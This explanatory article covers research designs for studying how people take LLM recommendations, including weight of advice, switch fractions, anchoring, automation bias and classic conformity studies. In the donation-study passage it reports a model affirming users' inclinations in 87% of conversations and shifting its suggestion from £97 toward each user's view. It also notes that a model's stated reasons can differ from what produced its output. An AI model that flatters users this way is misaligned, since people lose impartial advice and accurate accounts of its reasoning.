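# Anchoring, conformity and automation bias when people decide with LLM recommendations over several phases

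## How a multi-phase study of model recommendations works

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that have learned from huge collections of text to answer questions in ordinary language. People consult them about diagnoses, purchases, news stories and personal dilemmas. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. The model often responds with a recommendation, which here means an option or value that it proposes to a person who makes the final decision.

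People often choose what the model recommends, but the choice alone doesn't show why. They may have weighed the model's reasons and found them good. They may have deferred, which means adopting a recommendation because the model made it, without assessing the reasons. Or they may have already wanted that option. A single decision is consistent with all three explanations, so researchers observe many decisions and arrange them in phases. A phase is a block of decisions made under one condition, such as before, with or after the model's recommendations.

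### One study from start to finish

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people over three sessions, the first in week 0 and the last in week 4. In each session, participants saw pairs of a headline and an image, some of them real news and some AI-generated fakes. They judged whether each pair was real or fake and said how sure they were.

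In each session, a participant worked through four pairs, two real and two fake. For each pair, she first gave a rating, her initial choice. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with access to web search results, then started a conversation of up to nine rounds. The researchers had instructed it to argue against a wrong rating and reinforce a right one. Afterwards she rated the pair again, and this was her final choice.

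Next came an unaided phase, meaning one in which no recommendation appears. The participant judged four pairs that were new to her. In the second and third sessions she also saw two pairs from the session before, though the researchers left these old items out when they measured learning. The initial ratings did further work. In the first session they served as the unaided baseline, and in later sessions they amounted to a delayed follow-up, since some time had passed since the last conversation and the model had not yet weighed in on the new pair. (The baseline is slightly impure: the conversation about one pair came before the initial rating of the next. A stricter design puts a whole block of unaided decisions first.)

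The tool can look helpful or harmful, depending on which phase is measured. With the model's help, accuracy rose by 21% on average. On new pairs straight after the conversations, accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than in week 0. The initial ratings did not change significantly over the month.

Two features of the design limit what can be concluded from these numbers. First, before the study the team ran 55 pairs through the system and threw out the six that it misjudged, so a participant who deferred every time would have done very well. This is reasonable when the aim is to correct false beliefs, but it means the study offers little evidence on overreliance, which is accepting wrong recommendations that the person could have rejected. Second, nobody did the month's sessions without the AI. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a proposal for how to run such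 studies, notes that this makes it hard to attribute the decline to the AI. Boredom or a harder set of pairs in the last session could also have caused it.

### What each phase is for

The baseline records how people decide before they see any recommendations. It also lets researchers detect improvement from practice. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who never asked the AI for help still improved substantially between the first unaided phase and the last. If everyone had used the AI, that improvement could easily have been mistaken for a benefit of using it.

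Only the phase with recommendations records the initial choice, the recommendation and the final choice together, so researchers can measure influence there as it happens. But performance in that phase is a poor guide to what people can do afterwards. In the puzzle experiment, participants who used the AI scored 0.22 more correct items per minute in the aided phase than they later did unaided, while those who did not use it scored 0.15 fewer. Participants chose whether to ask for help, so part of that contrast may come from differences between the people who asked and those who didn't.

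An unaided phase after the recommendations tests for carry-over, an effect of earlier recommendations on choices people later make alone. If a participant repeats the model's answer on an item from the earlier phase, she may have come to believe it or may just remember it. A new item has no answer to remember, so a change there suggests something more general, such as a new criterion or habit. Trattner insists on new items for this reason.

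When a study tests people on new items, it needs both positive and negative cases. In a reanalysis of data from 289 medical students, *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) describes the problem with using only one kind. The students had practised a simulated diagnosis under different kinds of AI support and then judged 30 unaided cases that depended on a hidden diagnostic sign. The right answer was "positive" in every case, so a student who had learned to spot the sign would get the same score as one who had merely become readier to say "positive".

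A delayed follow-up shows whether a change lasts. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), participants talked with a model set up to favour a particular moral outlook, and the researchers measured their moral leanings before, after and again later. Participants who talked with the deontological model leaned less towards deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, at the third measurement than at the second, but still more than at the start. The researchers needed all three measurements to see both how far people moved at first and how much of that shift faded.

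A multi-phase study still needs a comparison group, because the scores of people who used the AI mean little on their own. In the reading-comprehension experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 85 people worked with an AI that the researchers then took away, while 83 worked without one throughout. On the last three problems, which everyone did without AI, the first group solved 0.76 on average and the second 0.89.

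Trattner goes further and asks for two comparison groups, one that practises the same task without AI and one that spends the time on something unrelated. People who practised with an AI may do better than those who did not practise but worse than those who practised without it. Whether the AI helped or hindered their learning would then depend on the comparison group.

### The judge-advisor format

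Psychologists studied the sequence of initial choice, recommendation and final choice before language models existed. They call it the judge-advisor system, in which the "judge" makes the decision and the "advisor" can only offer an opinion. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies from 2006 to 2020, continuing from an earlier review, *Advice taking and decision-making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006). In a typical laboratory study, a participant answers some numerical questions, sees an anonymous stranger's answers, and revises their own. This takes minutes, and the judge and advisor have no relationship before or after the study.

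The best-established finding is that people underuse advice. On average they move about a third of the way from their own estimate to the advisor's, while the usual benchmark is to weight the two equally. Kämmer and colleagues found weaker evidence of underuse when people choose between options instead of estimating a quantity. One of the explanations they list, which matters a good deal for language models, is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but usually not the advisor's.

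Later studies replaced the human advisor with a machine. In *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, Introzzi (2025) found that advice from a model that handles both images and text improved people's estimates, but on average the advised estimates were no better than those of the person or the model alone, whichever was better. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) showed participants the machine's advice only when it disagreed with their initial choice, because none of ten students had changed a choice that the advice confirmed during preparation for the main experiment. This saves time, but it also means that participants could tell whether the machine agreed with them by whether advice appeared. Asking for an initial choice at all may also change how people treat what follows, as discussed later in connection with order.

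### Weight of advice, acceptance and switching

For numerical estimates the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (recommendation − initial)

Suppose a person first estimates 40, the model recommends 60, and the person settles on 50. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 10/20 = 0.5, meaning the person moved halfway to the recommendation. The value is 0 if the person keeps the first estimate and 1 if they adopt the recommendation. Moving away from the recommendation gives a negative value, which researchers commonly set to zero. If the first estimate equals the recommendation, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined.

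Averages of this number can mislead because they may not describe how any one person responded. The mean weight is 0.3 if ten people each move 30% of the way to the advice, but also if three adopt it fully and seven ignore it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) deals with this by first counting how many people change their answer at all, and then measuring how far they move. Between 34% and 54.5% of responses changed, depending on the experiment.

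Choices between options need different measures. The acceptance rate is the share of decisions in which the final choice matches the recommendation, whatever the reason. The switch fraction is the share of decisions in which the person switched to the recommended option, counting only those where the initial choice differed from it. Here are ten made-up decisions between options A and B.

| Decision | Initial choice | Recommendation | Final choice | Accepted | Switched |
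|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | yes | – |
| 2 | B | B | B | yes | – |
| 3 | A | B | A | no | no |
| 4 | A | A | A | yes | – |
| 5 | B | B | B | yes | – |
| 6 | B | A | A | yes | yes |
| 7 | A | A | A | yes | – |
| 8 | B | B | B | yes | – |
| 9 | A | B | A | no | no |
| 10 | B | B | B | yes | – |

The person accepted the model's recommendation in 8 out of 10 cases, an acceptance rate of 80%. They initially disagreed with the model three times and switched to its recommendation once, so the switch fraction is 1 out of 3. A study that doesn't record initial choices can measure only the acceptance rate.

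Real experiments have the same gap. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 people guess from census profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 guesses, and in half of the conditions saw the model's guess before choosing whether to submit their own or the model's. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. If their errors had been independent, participants and the model would have agreed on 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 57.5% of the profiles before anyone saw a recommendation. Participants did worse on the profiles the model was less sure of, which suggests the actual overlap was larger. An acceptance rate of nearly 60% could therefore occur even if the recommendations had no influence.

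Zhang and colleagues reported the acceptance rate as "agreement percentage" and the switch fraction as "switch percentage", and considered the second measure stricter. The choice of measure affected their conclusion about three groups of participants, who saw the model's confidence, an explanation or neither. The groups differed significantly in how often they switched but not in how often they agreed. Each group had nine people, so the result is shaky, but it is to be expected, since agreement percentage mixes a few contested decisions with many uncontested ones.

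The switch fraction also has weaknesses. In the table, it is based on three decisions, and the items on which a person and a model disagree are not a random sample of all items. This selection problem needs separate treatment.

### Three mechanisms, one accepted recommendation

Suppose the initial choice is on record and the person did switch. There are three usual explanations apart from good reasons.

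In anchoring, a person's judgment shifts toward a value or option they saw beforehand, whether or not it is informative. Even a number from a roulette wheel can be an anchor.

People conform when they shift their judgment toward the opinions others express, because they take those opinions as evidence or because disagreeing is uncomfortable. Unlike anchoring, conformity requires that they see the recommendation as somebody's opinion, or at least something like one.

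Automation bias occurs when a person uses an automated recommendation instead of searching for and checking evidence themselves. Its signs are the searches and checks the person skipped.

Suppose a grants officer can fund one of two projects. She has skimmed both applications and prefers the first. The model recommends the second and gives a paragraph of reasons, and she funds the second. If the cause was anchoring, reading about the second project made its merits come to mind more easily when she looked again. If it was conformity, she took the model's recommendation as a sign that she had missed something, or she didn't want to sign a form that showed her disagreeing with the model. If it was automation bias, she skipped the budget checks she had meant to do on both projects because she already had a recommendation.

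In all three cases, the study records the same initial choice, recommendation and final choice. It would also record the same thing if she had read the paragraph, opened the budgets, found that the model was right and changed her mind. The mechanisms can also occur together, since an officer who skips the budgets may be uneasy about disagreeing. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher has to change something, for instance by telling her that the recommendation came from a coin toss, or record something besides her choices, such as which files she opened.

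Deference describes how the person adopted the recommendation. Either conformity or automation bias could lead to it, so it is not a fourth mechanism on this list.

### When the adviser is a language model

A language model gives an argument along with its number, unlike the stranger in a judge-advisor experiment, who gives only the number. If people discount advice partly because they cannot see the reasons behind it, they should discount a model's advice less when it explains its reasons. However, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found what its title states, which suggests the reasons may not be what persuades people. The reasons a model gives can also differ from whatever actually produced its output, which Eigner and Händler (2024) list among the known faults of language models in *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making*. A person can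 therefore weigh those reasons carefully and still learn nothing about why the model made its recommendation.

The conversation is also open-ended, and the user steers it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and a third group got no advice. The model wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, and the human advisers wrote 64.5. The model gave reasons for its recommendations far more often, and it affirmed what the user was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. Participants rated it as more rational, trustworthy and convincing. But the final donations did not differ significantly, averaging £25.8 after talking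 to the model, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice.

The model's recommendations may be part of the explanation. When asked the same question outside a conversation, the model gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with participants, it suggested an average of £36.7, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.9. Maier and colleagues interpret the drop from £97 as the model accommodating the user's point of view.

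This complicates the measures above, which assume that the recommendation doesn't depend on the participant. Imagine a participant who starts at £20, hears a suggestion of £35 and ends at £30. Her weight of advice is 10/15, or 0.67, so she seems easily influenced. Measured against the £97 that the model would have proposed on its own, her weight of advice is 10/77, or 0.13. Both figures are correct, but the first is high partly because the model had already adjusted its suggestion toward her starting amount. In about a third of the conversations, the model never named an amount, so weight of advice can't be calculated.

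This kind of influence can also fail to show up in group averages. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants wrote advice about a dilemma before and after discussing it with an LLM, and then wrote about a new dilemma without one. The advice they wrote after the discussion was more similar to the messages the LLM had sent them than to messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. But participants did not converge on a common answer, so a researcher who looked only for a shared shift toward the model's view could have missed the effect.

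An experimenter can avoid this problem by fixing the recommendation in advance and showing every participant the same text. The weight of advice then has the same meaning as it did in studies with human advisers, but participants can't go back and forth with the model as people ordinarily do.

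## Anchoring on a recommendation

A number can move people's judgments even when nobody recommends it. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) recounts the best-known demonstration, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. They spun a wheel numbered 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, while those who saw 65 estimated 45%.

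The anchoring index turns this into a single figure:

anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, that gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55 = 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) credits the measure to Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995). The index compares two groups who saw different anchors, so it requires no initial estimate, unlike the weight of advice, but it doesn't show how far any one person moved.

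The number on the wheel is unrelated to the United Nations, so any movement toward it is a mistake. Moving toward a language model's recommendation may be sensible, because the recommendation usually carries information. Most of the disagreement about anchoring on AI advice comes from this difference.

### Why an anchor pulls

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. A person starts at the anchor, moves toward more plausible answers and stops too soon. Suppose someone thinks that anything between 25% and 45% is plausible. With the same knowledge, she stops at 25% if she starts from 10%, and at 45% if she starts from 65%. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites Epley and Gilovich (2006), who argued that people stop early partly because of time pressure and mental load.

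Another explanation is selective accessibility. When people consider whether the answer could be near the anchor, they think of facts that fit it. A participant who wondered whether the figure was above 65% might have thought of newly independent states that had joined the UN, while one who wondered about 10% might have thought of territories still under colonial rule. Each would then estimate from a biased sample of what they knew, without adjusting from the anchor. A language model usually supplies reasons that fit its own recommendation, so the person may not even have to recall any.

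These explanations suggest different remedies. If people stop adjusting too soon, more time should weaken the anchor. If they are working from one-sided evidence, more time may just produce more evidence for the same side, and they would need to look for evidence on the other side.

A third account treats anchoring as a sensible way to save effort. Collins cites Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), who argued that starting from an anchor and adjusting can be the best strategy once the effort of thinking is taken into account. Suppose a person's starting point is 40 points off and each round of thought halves the remaining error, so successive rounds remove 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 points. If a round is worth the effort only when it removes more than 3 points, she stops after three rounds, 5 points short. If a deadline raises that threshold to 6 points, she stops after two rounds, 10 points short.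 Her answer leans toward the anchor both times, even though she stopped at a sensible point. This account mostly agrees with the insufficient-adjustment account and adds a reason why adjusting too little can be sensible.

### Predicted ratings as anchors

Recommender systems predict how much a person will like a film or a product, and many websites display the prediction as a rating. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, tested whether viewers anchor their own ratings on the displayed one. A workshop paper in the *DecisionsRecSys11 Proceedings* (2011) describes the same three experiments in detail, none of which used a language model.

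In the first study, 206 people watched the same sitcom episode and rated it from 1 to 5. Before rating it, some saw a number that the researchers had made up and presented as the system's prediction of their rating. The average rating was 2.78 when the prediction was 1.5, 3.48 when it was 4.5, and 3.22 when there was no prediction. Calculated with means instead of medians, the anchoring index is (3.48 − 2.78) / (4.5 − 1.5) = 0.23.

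In the second experiment, the researchers showed some viewers a working recommender system's predictions unaltered and showed others the predictions with 1.5 points added or subtracted. Viewers who saw a raised prediction rated the show 0.40 points above the system's actual prediction, and those who saw a lowered one rated it 0.12 points below. Showing an unaltered prediction made no difference compared with showing none.

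In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each saw many predictions that the researchers had shifted by different amounts. Ratings moved by an average of 0.35 points for every point of shift, and the relationship was roughly linear. The correlation between the shift and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but varied widely between people, from −0.27 to 0.87.

The first experiment also varied whether people saw the prediction before or after watching the show. If an anchor works by changing how people watch, it should have less effect when they see the prediction afterwards. The workshop paper found no significant difference between the two orders and concluded that the anchor works when people come up with their rating. This counts against the version of selective accessibility in which the anchor shapes the experience itself, but it doesn't rule out the version about memory, because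 a viewer who sees "4.5" after the credits may still think back to the funnier scenes.

Some viewers also read that the system was in an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. For them, the gap between high and low predictions shrank from 0.70 points to 0.25 and was no longer significant. Adomavicius and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems, so it can't come purely from having a number in mind. That is plausible, but this comparison is weak support for it. Going by the published means and standard deviations, the two gaps differ by 0.45 points with a standard error of about 0.35, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

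Anchoring can also affect later predictions, because recommender systems learn from the ratings people give. If a high prediction inflates a rating, the prediction looks more accurate than it was, and the system uses the inflated rating to make its next ones.

### Wrong predictions and time limits

Rastogi and colleagues tested anchoring on an AI's prediction of whether a student would pass or fail a class. The AI was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and participants in the first experiment saw only its prediction. The analysis starts from a formula for how someone might combine what they know:

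odds of "pass" = (evidence ratio)^α × (AI ratio)^β × (prior odds)^γ

The evidence ratio measures how much better the student's details fit a pass than a fail. The AI ratio makes the same comparison for the AI's prediction, and the prior odds are what the person believed beforehand. If the person combined the three correctly, every exponent would be 1. Anchoring means that β, the exponent on the AI ratio, is greater than 1, so the person gives the AI's prediction too much weight.

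The first experiment had 47 participants. They practised on 15 students, guessing first and then seeing the correct answer and the AI's prediction. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched the claim. Participants then judged 36 test cases, this time seeing the AI's prediction before they decided. The researchers had reversed eight correct predictions, and the AI was right in only 58.3% of the test cases. Each participant completed four blocks in random order, which allowed 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds per case.

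On the reversed cases, participants disagreed with the AI 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues take this as support for the idea that people adjust too little from an anchor. The statistical evidence is weak because the confidence interval for the trend barely excludes zero. Collins also points out that the researchers hadn't preregistered their analysis.

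Even a solid result would have another explanation. People can read more of the student's details in 25 seconds than in 10, so they have better evidence of their own. In the formula, this strengthens the evidence ratio and leaves β unchanged. Someone who never treated the prediction as a starting point, but accepted it unless she saw a clear reason not to, would also disagree more when she had time to find reasons.

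The second experiment, with 479 people, casts further doubt on extra time as the remedy. The AI no longer had access to three useful facts about each student that participants could still see. On cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the group working without it was right 61.8% of the time. Of the four groups with AI, one that had 17.5 seconds for every case was right on 36.4% of these cases, and one that had 25 seconds for them was right on 37.5%.

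Another group had the same 25 seconds but also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. This group was right on 43.8% of these cases, significantly more often than the other groups with AI. Knowing when to doubt the AI seems to have helped people more than extra time to think.

### Following a model said to be 85% accurate

Collins objects to calling any of this a bias. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, and the practice cases supported this, so participants had good reason to follow it. To avoid losing accuracy when the AI was wrong, they would have had to ignore it on only those cases, which they had no way of identifying.

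A short calculation shows how strong the case for following the AI was. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time, about as often as participants were when deciding alone in the second experiment, and her errors are independent of the model's. When she and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right, because there are only two options.

| Model's accuracy | Model right, person wrong | Person right, model wrong | Share of disagreements in which the model is right |
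|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.340 | 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.090 | 0.340 / 0.430 = 79% |
| 58% | 0.58 × 0.40 = 0.232 | 0.60 × 0.42 = 0.252 | 0.232 / 0.484 = 48% |

Someone who believes the 85% figure and has no special confidence in her own answer should switch every time. Her switch fraction of 1 would result from sound reasoning from a false premise. If she knew the model was right only 58% of the time, switching would be slightly worse than tossing a coin.

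The independence assumption overstates how often the person is right when the two disagree. The same cases are often hard for both people and models, and if they tend to make the same mistakes, both middle columns shrink by the same amount. Subtracting 0.05 from each in the first row leaves 0.29 and 0.04, and the model is then right in 88% of disagreements.

The same figures show why agreement rates can't be used to infer β. A prediction from a model that is right 85% of the time should multiply the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. At 58.3% accuracy, it should multiply them by only 1.4. If a researcher plugs in the true accuracy, a participant who believed the instructions would appear to have a β of about 5 (1.4^5.2 ≈ 5.7). She would look severely anchored even though she gave the prediction the weight its stated accuracy warranted.

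The remedy depends on which description is right. Slowing people down might help if they are anchored, but if they have been misinformed about the model's accuracy, the remedy is to correct that information, which is roughly what the low-confidence labels in the second experiment did.

Collins goes further and argues that people more often give AI too little weight. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. That is consistent with his view, but the same pattern would appear if people followed bad advice and rejected good advice. In the second experiment, people gained about as much accuracy when the AI was right as they lost when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was 61.9% without the AI and between 61.0% and 61.9% with it.

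### Pathologists and a cell detector

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 experts doing a task from their own work, and nobody gave them an inflated accuracy figure. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did the same images again two weeks later with a prediction from an AI. The AI was an object detector, a program that finds and classifies cells in an image, not a language model. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

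Rosbach and colleagues used a regression to predict participants' second estimate from their first one and the AI's prediction. Overall, the first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. The weights were 0.57 and 0.41 without the countdown, and 0.50 and 0.48 with it. The researchers conclude that the experts anchored on the AI, and more so under time pressure. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

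The experts gave the AI a weight of 0.44, slightly too little by the usual benchmark of equal weighting. A positive weight shows anchoring only in the loose sense that the experts' estimates were correlated with the AI's predictions.

The design also makes it hard to tell how much of the 0.44 reflects the AI's influence. An expert who ignored the AI and looked at each image again would still give second estimates that resembled the AI's predictions, because both track the true percentages. If her first estimates and the AI's predictions were equally accurate, with independent errors, the regression would give them equal positive weights. Each weight would be 0.45 if the error variance were one-fifth of the variance in true percentages across the images.

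Time pressure could shift the weights in the same way. The countdown raised the average error of the experts' unaided estimates from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. A noisier first estimate predicts the second one less well, so the regression gives more weight to the AI's prediction even if no expert relied on it more.

Some of the influence was probably real. When experts had the AI's help, their average error fell to 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 points with it, although practice may have contributed. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert's estimate moved to the AI's side of the 25% threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. The move corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38.

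A third round without the AI, or a group that did the second round unaided, would have shown how much estimates change on their own. The workshop paper on recommender ratings describes an earlier experiment that included this check. People who rated films a second time without seeing a prediction were highly consistent, but when the researchers showed a prediction one point above or below the original rating, the new ratings moved toward it.

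### Tests with language models

Recent experiments with language models are closer to everyday use, but most don't separate anchoring from other influences. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered questions, read an AI's analysis and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Some wrote that they had deferred to the analysis because it seemed reliable or expert, and other explanations were consistent with anchoring or loss aversion. The paper acknowledges that these explanations don't isolate the causes. People also can't report an anchor they didn't notice, and an analysis that contains good reasons should change minds even without anchoring.

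*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) used a design that could separate some of these influences. Participants answered ten yes-or-no reasoning questions and rated their confidence. Some then saw a model's answers, others saw both the answers and the model's stated confidence, and both groups could revise their own answers. If the stated confidence changes how much people revise, they are weighing the model's answer as evidence. But the answers were the model's real ones, so revising toward them could be reasonable in either group.

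In subjective tasks, there may also be no correct answer against which to judge the movement. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) studied crowdworkers who labelled texts while seeing an LLM's suggestions. The concern was that people would confirm a label because it was plausible, when they might have chosen a different one on their own. As with any acceptance rate, counting how often they take the suggestion can't show whether this happened.

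The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues avoids the deception that Collins complains about. The researchers told participants that they really would be talking to an LLM or a person, and that a winner's decision about the £97 would be carried out. On average, the model suggested more than people donated without advice, so anchoring should have raised donations, but people who talked to the model didn't give more. This is evidence against a strong anchoring effect in open conversation, but the test is imperfect because only the people who received advice had to state a preference first, and that figure may have anchored them.

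### What would still count as anchoring

Collins's objection doesn't apply to the wheel experiment. If people know that a number is uninformative and still move their estimates toward it, no belief about its accuracy can justify the change. The equivalent for AI advice is a recommendation that people know is random.

Most recommendations carry information, so a researcher has to work out how far people are justified in moving toward them. This requires telling people the model's true accuracy and measuring their own accuracy in an unaided phase. If a person knows that she is right 60% of the time and the model 58%, switching to the model's answer in most disagreements is more than the evidence supports.

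An average isn't enough for this, because people know more about some items than others. Take someone who is right 60% of the time overall but 90% of the time when she feels sure. Against a model with 85% accuracy and independent errors, she should switch when she is merely guessing. When she feels sure, the model is right in only 0.085 of 0.220 disagreements, or 39%, and she should keep her answer. If she gives it up anyway, she has put too much weight on the recommendation. (If she also rejects the model's answer when she is guessing, she has the opposite problem on other items, and the average may hide both. Signal detection analysis can help to separate poor discrimination from a general readiness to agree.)

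Feedback gives people another way to learn how good the advice is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) paired decision-makers with either GPT-5 or another person, and called both "an advisor". It made some advisers helpful and others mixed, and gave the decision-makers feedback. In a design like this, it becomes harder to justify believing the adviser is accurate as the errors accumulate. People who kept following a poor adviser would be giving its advice too much weight, but habit or trust could explain that just as well as anchoring.

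Anchoring also remains a good explanation when the effect of the same information depends on how it is displayed. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues compared ways of displaying a predicted rating. Graphical displays biased people's own ratings less than numbers did, though no display removed the effect completely. This was partly because people gave their ratings on a matching scale. If they had used the prediction only as evidence, the format shouldn't have mattered much, unless the graphical version was harder to read precisely.

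The joke ratings are also harder to explain as a response to useful information. Someone who has just read a joke knows how funny she found it, so a system's guess about her reaction can add very little. She might learn from it how other people use the scale, or wonder whether she missed the point. But ratings changed by 0.35 points for every point the guess was shifted, which is a lot to attribute to those effects.

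## Conformity to a model's opinion

Conformity, unlike anchoring, is a response to an opinion, and psychologists first studied it in groups of people. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which seven to nine male students saw one line on a card and three on another, and each said aloud which of the three matched the first in length. All but one of the students were working for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 rounds those students all gave the same wrong answer. The remaining student answered near the end.

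The 123 students in Asch's experiment went along with the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. People who do the same task without group pressure make mistakes less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the students never went along, while some did nearly every time.

In interviews afterwards, participants who had gone along with the majority gave different reasons. Some had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the majority was right. Some didn't want to spoil the experimenter's results. Others took the disagreement as a sign of a deficiency in themselves, which they tried to hide. The first group treated the majority's answer as evidence about the lines, while the other two worried about how people would react.

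In the same year, Deutsch and Gerard named these two kinds of influence in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Under informational influence, a person accepts what others say as evidence about reality. Under normative influence, she conforms to what others expect of her to win approval and avoid rejection. The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. Someone can say things she doesn't believe in order to fit in, or believe an opponent she doesn't want to agree with.

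### Separating the two influences

If people conform because of what others will think, they should conform less when others can't see their answers. Deutsch and Gerard tested this with 101 students and a version of the line task. Each student judged two series of 18 cards, one with the lines in view and one from memory. Students who sat face to face with three of the experimenter's helpers averaged 7.08 errors in the group's direction. Others averaged 5.92 when they sat behind partitions, pressed buttons to answer and saw the other participants' supposed answers as lights on a panel.

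Deutsch and Gerard attributed the difference to normative influence. They thought much of what remained was informational, since students doing the task alone averaged less than one error. But the remainder isn't purely informational, because many of the students behind partitions didn't realise that the others couldn't identify their answers.

A third condition shows that privacy doesn't remove normative pressure when people share a goal. Students again sat behind partitions, but this time the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the members of the five most accurate groups out of twenty. Errors rose to 12.47, even though errors now hurt the group's chances. Seven of the 15 students in this condition mentioned a sense of obligation to the others, which nobody did in the condition without a prize. (The prize may also have made the other members look more careful, and so made their answers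 better evidence. Deutsch and Gerard assumed that students in both conditions already believed the others were trying to be accurate.)

Group size is a less decisive test of whether people conform because they treat others' answers as evidence or because disagreeing is uncomfortable. In Asch's experiments, students erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. With four to fifteen opponents, the rate stayed between 31% and 37%. If students had treated each opponent as a separate piece of evidence, more opponents should have had more influence. The rate may have levelled off because disagreeing with three people is about as uncomfortable as disagreeing with fifteen. But students may also have doubted that the tenth person's answer was independent of the first nine, which would make the levelling-off a sensible response to evidence.

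In Asch's experiments, students made only a quarter as many errors when one other person gave the right answer. That person gave the student both company in disagreeing and evidence for the right answer, so Asch also tried a dissenter who chose a line even further from the right length than the majority's. Errors still fell to 9%, although this dissenter provided no evidence for the right answer. Normative influence easily explains the drop, since the student was no longer the only one to disagree. Informational influence could also explain it, because a group that can't agree on an easy question is a less credible source.

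Asking people to commit to an answer first also reduces conformity. Deutsch and Gerard had some of the students behind partitions write down their own judgment before seeing anyone else's. Errors dropped from 5.92 to 3.90 when students wrote on a pad that they then erased, and to 1.38 when they signed the sheet and handed it in. Studies that record an initial choice before showing the model's recommendation may therefore make people harder to influence.

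Students who did the memory series first also made more errors, averaging 5.71 across both series, compared with 4.12 for those who started with the lines in view. Deutsch and Gerard interpreted this to mean that people give in more easily when they are unsure, and that giving in once makes them more likely to do so again. A person who first uses a model on questions she finds hard might likewise keep agreeing with it on questions she could answer herself.

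### Judgments that outlast the group

Another test is to have people answer again after the group has left. The best-known example uses a task with no obvious right answer. A stationary point of light in a dark room appears to move. In *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935), Muzafer Sherif showed people such a light 100 times and asked how far it had moved. According to the encyclopedia entry *Autokinetic Effect*, people who judged alone each settled on their own range, anywhere from one to ten inches, but their estimates converged when they judged together.

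Sherif (1937), in *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes*, concluded that someone who judges a light with a group and later sees it alone still judges it by the group's range and norm. *A Study in Ego Functioning* describes an experiment by Bovard in which people judged alone, then with a prestigious partner, and then alone again four weeks later. People whose estimates had changed more with the partner kept more closely to the shared norm in the final session.

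Fear of disapproval doesn't explain this persistence well, since the partner was no longer there to disapprove. The persistence also doesn't prove that people had accepted the group's estimates as evidence. They had nothing to check their own estimates against, so they may have kept using whatever scale they had learned, including one based on answers they had said aloud themselves. An anchor could also have had this effect.

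*Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958) distinguishes three ways of accepting influence. In compliance, a person goes along to win approval or avoid disapproval. In identification, she does so because of her relationship with whoever is influencing her. In internalisation, she adopts a view because it fits her own values. Kelman wanted to predict which changes would be superficial and temporary, and which would become part of a person's beliefs. He expected compliance to stop when nobody is watching, identification to stop when the relationship no longer matters to her, and an internalised view to remain.

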